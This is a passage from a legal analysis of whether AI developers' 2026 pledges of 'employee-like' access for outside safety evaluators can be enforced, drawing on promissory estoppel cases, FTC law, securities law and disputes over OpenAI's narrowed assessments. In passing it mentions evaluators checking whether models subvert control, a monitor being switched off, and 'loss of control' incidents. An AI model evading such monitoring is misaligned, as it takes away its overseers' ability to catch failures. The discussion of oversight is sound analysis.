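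The evaluator also has to show that the person who made the promise could speak for the company. The best evidence is the original message, the sender's job title and any reply in which a manager confirmed the promise. If the promise was made by phone, the evaluator should write to the company the same day, setting out what it understood. A promise to the public also raises the question of whether the company was addressing the evaluator.

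### What a phone call from Yahoo was worth

The Barnes case began when Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work contact details. Strangers began calling and visiting her office. She asked Yahoo by mail to remove the profiles and got no answer for months. The day before a local news program planned to report the story, Yahoo's communications director phoned her. The director offered to walk her statements over to the responsible division and said the division would take care of the matter. Barnes said she relied on this and did nothing more. About two months later the profiles were still up, and she sued.

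Yahoo relied on section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The appeals court rejected Barnes's negligence claim on that ground, because removing content is part of a publisher's work. It let the claim about the promise continue, since any duty under that claim came from the promise itself. In December 2009 the trial court refused to dismiss that claim, according to the Digital Media Law Project. Neither court had decided that Yahoo owed Barnes money.

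The ruling is useful to an evaluator mainly because it distinguishes a promise to one person from a general practice. O'Scannlain wrote that neither a general monitoring policy nor an attempt to help a particular person would create liability. A web page describing a developer's testing program is therefore weak evidence of a promise, while an email telling METR that it will have a particular checkpoint for six weeks is much stronger, even if nobody called it a contract. Proskauer's *Barnes v. Yahoo! Opinion on Remand* (2009) warned website operators not to let employees make promises they can't keep. Developers have the same reason to control who may promise access.

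### Reliance that the developer could foresee

The developer must have had reason to expect the kind of reliance that followed. An evaluator can show this with a hiring plan it sent to the developer, a shared research schedule, or a letter from the developer supporting the evaluator's grant application. If the evaluator had described a small pilot and then hired three people, the developer could argue that it had no reason to expect such a large expense. Under the official comments to section 90, it also matters whether the reliance was reasonable, definite and substantial.

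To prove actual reliance, the evaluator must show that it acted because of the promise. A job offer signed a week after the developer's letter supports the claim, but one signed a month before it does not. Board minutes that mention the promised access would also help. The claim fails if the evaluator would have hired the same researchers anyway, or if it only used free credits and spent nothing of its own.

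A developer may argue that it never had to grant access, so the evaluator lost nothing it was entitled to. A Missouri appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Katz v. Danny Dare* (1980). The company had promised an employee, I. G. Katz, a pension of $13,000 a year for life to persuade him to retire from a job that paid about $23,000 a year. After three years it tried to halve the pension, and it argued that it could have fired Katz and paid nothing. The court ordered it to pay the full pension because Katz had relied on its promise to his detriment, whether or not he had a right to keep the job.

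Katz had strong evidence, though, because the board had formally resolved to pay him for life, and at 70 he could not go back to full-time work. An evaluator that can move its staff to another developer's models within a week has suffered much less harm.

### Whether past access promises more

A developer that has shared each new model with an evaluator for three years may never have promised to share the next one. By contrast, the Alabama man in *Kirksey v. Kirksey* (1845) did make a promise. He wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would give her a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved about sixty miles with her children. He housed them comfortably for two years, then moved them to an uncomfortable house in the woods and finally told them to leave. Most of the judges refused to enforce his promise because they considered it a mere gift. The judge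 who wrote the opinion disagreed. He thought the loss and inconvenience of her move were enough to make the promise binding.

A modern court would give more weight to the widow's reliance, because section 90 no longer requires a bargain. The court would still need to find a promise, though conduct can supply part of one. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a couple had often told their daughter that she would someday receive some of their land. Maine's highest court agreed that this was too vague to enforce by itself. But her father had also approved a building site, obtained the permit and built much of her $200,000 house himself. The court held that these acts could imply a promise to give her that site, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider them.

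A developer could similarly imply a promise of access. If it approved the design of a two-year study, helped install the equipment, and marked on the schedule which future checkpoints the evaluator would test, its conduct would suggest what access it was promising and for how long. Handing over three earlier models would, by itself, show only that it was willing to share those three.

Past generosity can also make it more reasonable to rely on an actual promise. ABA Journal's *Promise to Pay for Law School is Enforceable* describes a Minnesota man, Walter Fields, who promised to pay for his neighbor Marjorie Conrad to attend law school. She quit a $45,000-a-year job. An appeals court upheld an $87,000 judgment for her, finding her reliance reasonable because she knew Fields had paid tuition for others. But Fields admitted making the promise. An evaluator that had access in the past but was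 never promised continued access has a weaker claim, which will probably fail.

### Injustice and the broken promise to Dan Cohen

Judges have the most room to disagree about the last element, injustice. In October 1982 Dan Cohen, an associate of a candidate for governor of Minnesota, gave two newspapers court records that embarrassed a candidate on the rival ticket, after their reporters had promised not to name him. The editors decided that the source of the leak was news and printed his name. Cohen's employer fired him the same day, and a jury later awarded him $200,000 in compensation.

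The state's supreme court first ruled against him. Simonett (1990), who wrote both of its opinions, held that the promise was unenforceable as a contract because the reporters and their source were not thinking of a legally binding deal. The court also thought that promissory estoppel would interfere with freedom of the press. The US Supreme Court rejected that objection in 1991 and sent the case back. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.*, Simonett (1992) then upheld the $200,000 award under promissory estoppel.

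The Minnesota court thought that neither side held the higher moral ground, but that leaving Cohen without a remedy would be unjust. It gave particular weight to the newspapers' standards. The reporters testified that the editors should have honored the promise, and the editors conceded that they had never broken another such promise. The papers had not shown a compelling need to break this one. They could have described Cohen as someone close to the opposing campaign instead of naming him.

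An evaluator can look for the same kinds of evidence. It would help to have testimony that the developer's staff regarded access promises as binding, or proof that the developer kept similar promises to other evaluators. Balesni's recollection of asking OpenAI colleagues why they were still negotiating after Altman's pledge is some evidence of how staff saw such promises, but one employee's view is much weaker than the evidence from the two newspapers. The evaluator should also ask whether the developer could have addressed its concern less drastically, such as by pausing one risky test. A developer that had just discovered a leak of model weights would have a better excuse than the editors did.

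Cohen had also already given the reporters what they wanted and could not take it back. The closest parallel is an evaluator that discloses its unpublished methods for defeating safeguards after the developer promises six months of testing, then loses access the next day. That evaluator should also claim breach of contract, because the disclosure may count as consideration. It should raise both claims from the start. Cohen had argued only contract and fraud at trial, and the court said it rarely allowed a new theory on appeal.

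### Free access as a charitable gift

Section 90(2) removes one of these requirements for a "charitable subscription", a promise to give to a charity. The charity does not have to prove that it acted on the promise. The rule grew out of cases in which parishioners pledged money for a new church and the congregation started building before all the pledges were paid.

The Iowa Supreme Court took this approach in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone* (1974), when it made a telephone company honor a written pledge of $15,000 to a new college. Other courts have been more cautious. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had done little more than put the money in its budget. Even where section 90(2) applies, a court must find that enforcement is necessary to avoid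 injustice, and Abely points out that reliance remains relevant to that question.

A nonprofit evaluator could argue that free access is a charitable gift because the developer would otherwise charge for it, the recipient is a charity, and the public benefits from the research. The argument is strongest for a written promise of a fixed amount in API credits, which resembles a pledge of money paid in installments. It would be especially useful to a small group that planned its year around the credits but can't trace any particular expense to them.

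The argument is untested and has at least two weaknesses. A subscription normally gives a charity money or property to use for its own purposes, whereas access lets it use a service under the developer's rules. The developer may also want something from the arrangement, such as early warning of dangerous flaws or a favorable report to show customers. That makes the promise look less like charity, though it may help the evaluator prove a contract. A nonprofit that can prove it hired people because of the promise would be unwise to rely on section 90(2) alone.

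### Why the claim may fail in London and succeed in Sydney

English law also has a doctrine called promissory estoppel, but an evaluator generally cannot use it to sue for lost access. The modern rule comes from Denning (1946), in *Central London Property Trust Limited v High Trees House Limited*. A company had leased a new block of flats in 1937 for £2,500 a year. People left London during the war, and the landlord agreed to halve the rent. When the flats filled up again, the landlord claimed the full rent. Denning allowed the claim for the period after the flats had filled, but said the landlord could not have gone back on its promise for the war years.

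The tenant in *High Trees* used the promise only as a defense. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a wife tried to sue on one. During their divorce, her husband had promised her £100 a year, and she had given nothing in return. The Court of Appeal ruled against her, accepting the comparison of the doctrine to a shield rather than a sword. 33 Bedford Row's *Promissory Estoppel (Collatory Case)* quotes a 2018 ruling restating that the doctrine applies to a promise to give up an existing right but not to a promise to confer a new one. English law has a separate exception for promises of rights over land, but it would not help someone who lost access to an API.

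Under English law, if a developer promised not to enforce its ban on tests that try to defeat a model's safeguards, and then sued an evaluator for running them, the evaluator could still rely on that promise in its defense, but not to make the developer reopen the evaluator's account.

A long relationship does not change this. In *Baird Textile Holdings Ltd v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2001), the Court of Appeal considered a claim by a clothing manufacturer that had supplied the retailer for thirty years and depended on it for 30% to 40% of its turnover. Marks & Spencer ended the relationship without warning in October 1999, effective at the end of the production season. Baird claimed £53.6 million, arguing that it should have had three years' notice. By Baird's own account, the retailer had avoided a long-term contract to keep its flexibility.

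The court dismissed the case before trial. It found no contract and held that estoppel could not create the duty Baird wanted, even if Baird claimed only what it had lost by relying on the relationship. Lord Justice Mance wrote that businesspeople must know that management and intentions can change, and that they take a risk without contractual protection. The UK AI Security Institute would face the same difficulty if it sued in England over its "long-standing arrangements" with developers.

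Marks & Spencer's lawyers conceded that Baird's estoppel claim would have to go to trial if English law matched Australian law. The leading Australian case arose when the retailer Waltons negotiated to rent a store that Mr. and Mrs. Maher would build in Nowra, New South Wales. Australian Contract Law's *Waltons Stores v Maher* notes that the two sides had agreed on the terms and the rent. The Mahers signed their copy of the agreement in November 1983, and Mr. Maher demolished the old building to meet a tight deadline. Waltons never signed, because it was reconsidering its business strategy, and it told its solicitor to go slow although it knew work had begun. By the time Waltons withdrew in January, Mr. Maher had laid at least 60% of the brickwork.

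Australia's High Court upheld an award of damages to the Mahers. Brennan (1988), in *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd. v. Maher*, saw no logic in protecting someone who relied on a promise to give up a right but not someone who relied on a promise to create one. He added that people may normally walk away from negotiations, and that doing so is unconscionable only if they have led the other side to believe that they are already bound. An evaluator in Sydney would have a similar case if a developer said that their access agreement was as good as signed, then watched the evaluator buy equipment while privately considering whether to cancel the program.

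An evaluator cannot assume that its own country's rule on estoppel applies, because standard terms such as Anthropic's may choose another country's law.

### Why the remedy may be money

Even an evaluator that proves every element may not get its access back, because Section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". O'Scannlain noted that American courts have sometimes awarded what the promise would have been worth if kept, and sometimes only the reliance loss. The Missouri court awarded Katz the promised value of the pension. The reliance loss is what the person spent or gave up because of the promise, less what they can recover.

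The official comments illustrate the smaller award with an applicant for a radio dealership. A distributor mistakenly tells the applicant that the manufacturer has approved the franchise and that the first thirty radios are on the way. The applicant spends $1,150 getting ready but never receives the franchise. The distributor owes the $1,150 but not the profit on the thirty radios. In a second example, the distributor lies to the applicant, the manufacturer approves of the lie, and the applicant also has to buy a dead dealer's business. The manufacturer then owes the lost profit as well as the applicant's expenses.

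When a promise concerns access, courts have practical reasons to award money rather than order the developer to restore it. Such an order might require a judge to decide which new models it covers, whether a filter has made the access worse, and how to supervise two organizations that no longer trust each other. The developer may also have retired the model before the final judgment. If another supplier sells ordinary API access, the evaluator can use the money to buy it there.

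Section 90 does allow courts to order a party to keep a promise. In one of its official examples, a lender who promised not to foreclose on a mortgage for a set time must wait until that time has passed. An evaluator's argument for such an order would be strongest if the developer had promised a test before release, because money cannot replace that chance after launch. A court could also supervise an order to provide one named checkpoint for two weeks much more easily than an order to allow a year of embedded assessment.

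### What the nonprofit could recover

Suppose the nonprofit in the invented case gave nothing in return for the developer's promise, so it has no contract, but hired the three researchers and bought the equipment because of the letter. Suppose also that for three months after losing access, it cannot end the researchers' employment or give them other useful work.

Each researcher earns $15,000 a month, so three months of unavoidable pay for the three researchers comes to $135,000. The equipment cost $60,000, and the nonprofit can reuse $20,000 of it on other projects, which leaves a loss of $40,000. The total reliance loss is therefore $175,000. The nonprofit does not claim pay for the months before the cutoff, because the researchers had access then and could do their work.

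The developer would try to reduce each part of the claimed loss. If two of the researchers could have moved to other funded projects after one month, the unavoidable pay would fall to $75,000 and the total to $115,000. The developer might also point out that the nonprofit had already used the equipment for about a third of the promised year, which could reduce the equipment loss by roughly $13,000.

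The developer could also argue more broadly that the nonprofit would have paid these salaries even if access had continued. Under the comments to section 90, an award generally may not leave someone better off than if the other side had kept the promise. Mance had a similar doubt about Baird, which seemed to be claiming some losses that it would have suffered even with three years' notice. The nonprofit can reply that the salaries would have bought research if access had continued, but instead paid for three months of idle time. That reply is persuasive for the salaries, as long as the researchers had no other work to do.

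A termination clause changes the result because it limits how long the nonprofit could reasonably expect the access to last. The table assumes that the developer's letter contained the clause and that the nonprofit read it before hiring anyone.

| What the letter said about ending access | What the nonprofit could count on | Probable reliance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Twelve months | $175,000 |
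| Only for listed reasons, such as a security breach | Twelve months, unless one of those reasons arose | $175,000, or nothing if the developer had a listed reason |
| For any reason on 30 days' notice | 30 days after notice | Up to $34,500, the pay for the missing 23 days |
| At any time, without notice | No fixed period | Probably nothing |

A 30-day notice clause largely defeats the equipment claim, since the nonprofit would have faced the same loss after proper notice. The radio dealer recovered expenses even though such franchises were revocable at will, but the dealer never received one. A nonprofit could use that case if the developer told it to start hiring and then never opened the account, but the case is less helpful to one that has already had four months of access.

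If the clause is instead in standard terms that the nonprofit accepted, the claim is harder still, because American courts generally won't use promissory estoppel to override a valid contract on the same subject.

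## Deciding whether a public pledge binds the company

The invented developer made its promise in a letter to one nonprofit. Other promises are made publicly. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the kind of access that their own employees have. Such a pledge has no named recipient, so an evaluator who wants to enforce it must first show that the company was promising them anything. Regulators and shareholders may have a better claim, since a regulator can pursue a company that deceives its customers and shareholders can sue over false statements that affected the share price. However, neither kind of action is likely to restore an evaluator's access.

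### What the companies promised in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company promise "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outsiders who would work inside the company, and gave METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei added, "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

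The words "committing" and "now" make it hard for Anthropic to call this a mere hope. But the only word about duration is "ongoing", which suggests no planned end and leaves open how much notice Anthropic must give or whether it may replace one team with another. Press coverage made the promise sound firmer. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) calls the access "permanent", a word Amodei had applied to something slightly different. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as arguing that companies would find it easier to set standards together if "permanent embedded evaluators" could verify them, which a company could have without keeping any particular evaluator.

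Sam Altman answered on X the same day, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too. OpenAI's promise takes most of its content from Anthropic's. An evaluator would argue that Altman also adopted the word "ongoing", and Mikita Balesni, the former OpenAI researcher, described the pledge as one of "continued, employee-like access". OpenAI could reply that Altman endorsed an approach, not every word of a competitor's essay. Altman gave no date by which OpenAI would start.

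On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, and company president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Under a clause quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law eventually requires it.

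Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which also notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. People who call a deal morally binding usually mean that no court will enforce it. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords gave effect to a clause in which businesspeople had written that their agreement was only an honorable pledge. Trump's remark carries less weight than that clause because it is not part of the Accord, but nobody has pointed to evidence that the signatories intended a contract.

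The Accord would give an evaluator little even if a court could enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no testing method. A company could hire one firm for one assessment on ordinary commercial terms, turn METR away, and still comply. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start".

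### How companies kept their earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, one of which was to test their models internally and externally before release. Other companies joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored sixteen of the companies on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half, and most companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company might have lost points for work it did in private.

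Sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all". A company could keep the second promise by saying that outsiders took no part. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its 2024 commitments in how it released new models.

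More precise pledges have also led to disputes. OpenAI promised to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said it had not done so, and Altman then reaffirmed the promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Because the pledge gives a figure, an outsider who could see how OpenAI used its computers could settle the dispute quickly.

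### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI began to attach conditions soon after Altman's post. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 22 that the company had published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors published. In October, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* repeated an earlier Reuters finding that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

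The four agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16 differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the shortest, a six-week on-site pilot.

| | Duration | Scope | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, in two stages | Four claims about whether models subvert control | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
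| METR | A first phase on one training run; a second assessment awaits agreement | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The announced access consists of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Work during training runs | Models' internal workings, to find faults in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

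These are short pilots, whereas Altman had endorsed a plan for ongoing access. The assessors also lack the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce said that its assessment was not comparable to employee-level access.

The agreements also omit the evaluators' main job, which is to check whether a company does what it has promised. Amodei's plan began with that check, but thezvi observes that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and it seemed to thezvi close to ordinary contract work.

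Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. It will write two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that is the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo may then explain how the removal affects the conclusion. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For instance, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its findings. It could not repeat the engineer's statement unless it found the gap in the monitoring records.

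OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the four groups over time. OpenAI let them in voluntarily, and thezvi welcomes its choice of partners. OpenAI linked the agreements to the Accord, which they plausibly satisfy, but they do not yet satisfy what Altman promised in September. Because Altman set no deadline, OpenAI can say that it is still working toward employee-like access, and an evaluator would find it hard to say when it had broken the promise.

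### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's reply

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to mean "one part of one model's training", namely reinforcement learning (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a narrow scope would keep Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act on their creators' goals.

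Mark Chen of OpenAI called this only the initial access and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He confirmed that the training run was the largest reinforcement learning run, by computing power, that OpenAI had done. According to Infobae, the company did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

Nightingale took Apollo's side in a memo, calling the access "insufficient" for what Apollo has to check and less than OpenAI had announced. Its researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Von Arx had already criticized the program in November, so the memo is an informed opinion from a critic and doesn't settle what the agreement requires.

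OpenAI's announcement partly supports both sides. For the first stage, it listed selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behavior. The plural "models" favors Meinke. So does the fact that OpenAI expressly limits METR's work to the largest reinforcement learning run but states no such limit for Apollo's. Three of Apollo's four claims also concern matters outside training, such as what models did during internal use. But the words "selected" and "first stage" support Chen, since OpenAI may do the selecting and a first stage implies that more will follow.

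If the signed agreement is equally unclear, Altman's pledge might help Apollo interpret it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence from outside a contract to show what its words meant, if the words could reasonably have that meaning. Apollo could argue that both sides wrote "assessment" two months after OpenAI's chief executive had publicly promised employee-like access. But Apollo could not use the pledge to contradict clear terms, and OpenAI would answer that Apollo knew about the pledge and signed an agreement that gave it less access.

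OpenAI published a procedure for resolving disputes with its embedded assessors, and the two sides were still negotiating as of December 5. An evaluator in Apollo's position should make each request in writing and ask for any refusal in writing, since neither side has publicly cited a written refusal in this dispute.

### What Anthropic has done about its own pledge

Later in September, Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. The same day, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with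 the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

METR's arrangement is much closer to the pledge. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was removed.

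Anthropic gives only some evaluators these terms. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR had reached the top tier by mid-October.

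METR takes no money from AI companies and would pay for its own part of the work, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic also chose METR, and could presumably choose someone else next year. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation on embedded evaluators and described Anthropic's voluntary actions as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI toward keeping its word, but an evaluator deciding whether to hire staff would still want to know how much notice Anthropic must give METR before ending its access.

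### Whether an unnamed evaluator can enforce a pledge

A company can sometimes make a binding promise to strangers. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of a supposed flu remedy had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used the remedy as directed and still caught flu. The company added that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the smoke ball, caught flu, sued and won. The advertisement specified what a reader had to do and how much the company would pay. Altman and Amodei didn't ask evaluators to do anything in return for access, so an evaluator cannot accept their pledges the way Carlill accepted the company's offer.

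Promissory estoppel doesn't require a bargain, but the evaluator must show that it relied on the pledge and that the company should have expected it to. Amodei's essay names only METR, and only as an example. A small research group that hired people after reading Altman's post would have to explain why OpenAI should have foreseen the hiring.

Jorge Contreras, a law professor, proposed a way around this difficulty for patents in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015). Companies often announce that they will license certain patents on fair terms, or will not sue over them at all. In 2014, for example, Elon Musk promised that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its patented technology in good faith. A carmaker that later adopts the technology may have trouble proving that it did so because of the promise. Its engineers may have just followed the rest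 of the industry without ever reading the announcement.

Contreras borrows an idea from securities law to enforce a patent pledge for people who cannot prove that they relied on the pledge. Share prices reflect a company's statements, so American courts presume that an investor who bought at the market price relied on those statements, even though the investor has usually not read them all. Contreras would let courts similarly presume that the market relied on a patent pledge. The company could still try to rebut the presumption.

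The argument fits some promises to evaluators better than others. A public safe harbor for good-faith testing closely resembles a patent pledge, because the developer promises everyone not to sue. Keeping that promise to a thousand researchers is no harder than keeping it to one. Employee-like access requires desks, security checks and the time of busy engineers, so no company could offer it to everyone. Before a court could enforce a pledge of such access, it would have to choose who receives it.

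Market reliance is also still only a scholar's proposal. If a court adopted it, any evaluator that belonged to the market for safety assessments might be able to sue, and the court could order the developer to keep its promise. For now, an evaluator shouldn't spend money on the expectation that a court will apply it.

### When a broken pledge deceives customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. The FTC has often used Section 5 against companies that broke published privacy promises. Only the FTC can enforce the section, so an evaluator can complain to the agency but cannot sue under it.

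A deception case over evaluator access would need customers who cared about that access. A bank choosing between two AI models might well prefer the one whose developer advertises independent oversight, though someone using a chatbot to plan dinner probably would not. A company that makes a promise sincerely and later drops it has not necessarily deceived anyone, but it runs a much greater legal risk if it keeps advertising "employee-like access" to customers after limiting its evaluators to approved staff and six weeks of access.

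The FTC could require a developer to accept some outside scrutiny, but it could not easily make the developer readmit Apollo. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the settlement, finalized in 2012, required the company to get independent assessments of its privacy program every two years for twenty years. In the fall of 2026, the FTC opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. A settlement with one of them could conceivably contain a similar duty, but would probably let the company hire any qualified assessor.

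State law reaches further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its overseas factories could count as commercial speech, even though Nike was answering critics in a public debate. California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition could therefore apply. A developer that publishes a blog post about its auditors to reassure customers is doing something similar.

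Marc Kasky, who brought that case, had not lost anything. California voters changed the law in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. An evaluator that paid for API access because of a false claim could try to meet this test. If it won, a court could order the developer to stop making the claim and refund the evaluator. These laws don't provide damages for wasted salaries. The state attorney general can sue without showing a loss and can also seek civil penalties.

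California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was only one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. ITPro's account doesn't mention false safety statements or Altman's pledge, so it gives no reason to think California regards the narrowing of access as deception. A judgment or settlement could still affect evaluators if it required OpenAI to accept outside monitoring.

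### What shareholders could recover

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which gave many more people a possible claim. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, a buyer of shares must prove that the company made a materially false statement knowingly or recklessly, that the buyer relied on it, and that it caused a loss. To prove reliance, investors can usually use the presumption that Contreras borrowed. Investors who can trace their shares to a public offering have an easier claim over false statements in the offering documents, because they don't have to prove that the company knew the statements were false.

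Suppose Anthropic told investors that METR still had full access, a month after withdrawing METR's accounts. If the share price fell once the truth came out, people who had bought shares in the meantime might have a good case. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also bring a case. If Anthropic instead announced on the day of the withdrawal that it was ending the arrangement, investors might be unhappy, but the company would have told them the truth.

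Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. That warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim they didn't know about the general danger, but it would not excuse a false statement about who is checking for that danger.

OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Altman said in September that it would delay a listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The rule against fraud also covers private share sales, so a large investor in one of OpenAI's funding rounds could sue if the company had lied about its evaluators. In all these cases, any money goes to the shareholders. An evaluator might benefit if a company restored access to calm its investors, but could not demand access.

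### The defense that a pledge was only an aspiration

Companies accused of deception or fraud often argue that nobody should have taken their statements as fact. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the company's chief executive, who had promoted its ethics code, resigned over breaches of it. The federal appeals court for California ruled for Hewlett-Packard because such a code expresses aspirations and does not assure investors that everyone will comply. A court would probably treat a developer's statement that it values independent scrutiny the same way.

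Opinions get some protection as well. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a company doesn't make a false statement merely because its sincere opinion turns out to be wrong. But it may mislead investors if it leaves out facts that undercut the opinion. A chief executive who had received three letters from evaluators complaining that they lacked the access they needed would risk liability by writing "we believe our evaluators have the access they need."

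Under California law, a promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it, and a promise made without that intention can be fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), an employer persuaded Andrew Lazar to leave New York for a job in Los Angeles with assurances about security and pay that it allegedly never meant to honor. The state's supreme court let him sue for fraud. Breaking a promise does not by itself prove that the speaker never intended to keep it. The conditions OpenAI published on September 22, ten days after Altman's post, show that the company wanted limits on access, but they are weak evidence that Altman never meant to grant it.

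Altman's remark that evaluators are a good idea is an opinion, while the remark that OpenAI would adopt them is a promise without a date. OpenAI's November phrase "deep access" is too vague to prove false. Anthropic's statement that six METR employees have its hardware and can use its internal systems is more useful to a lawyer than Amodei's entire September essay, because anyone who can see the records could check the statement.

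### What happened to OpenAI's founding promises

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had promised to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit and had broken that promise by building a business with Microsoft. OpenAI denied making any enforceable promise. Much of Musk's evidence came from the company's early public statements and emails among its founders.

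In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She thought it a toss-up whether Elon Musk would prove that his donations had come with binding conditions. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and in May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, so the trial court never decided whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding.

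Musk had much stronger evidence of a personal promise than an evaluator who read about access on X would have. The founders had written to him directly, and he had given them money. The case therefore gives evaluators without such dealings little reason for optimism. It also shows that waiting to sue is risky, especially when the company can claim to be fulfilling its pledge gradually. An evaluator who thinks a developer has broken its word should ask a lawyer when the time limit for suing began.

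### The nonprofit and a chief executive's post

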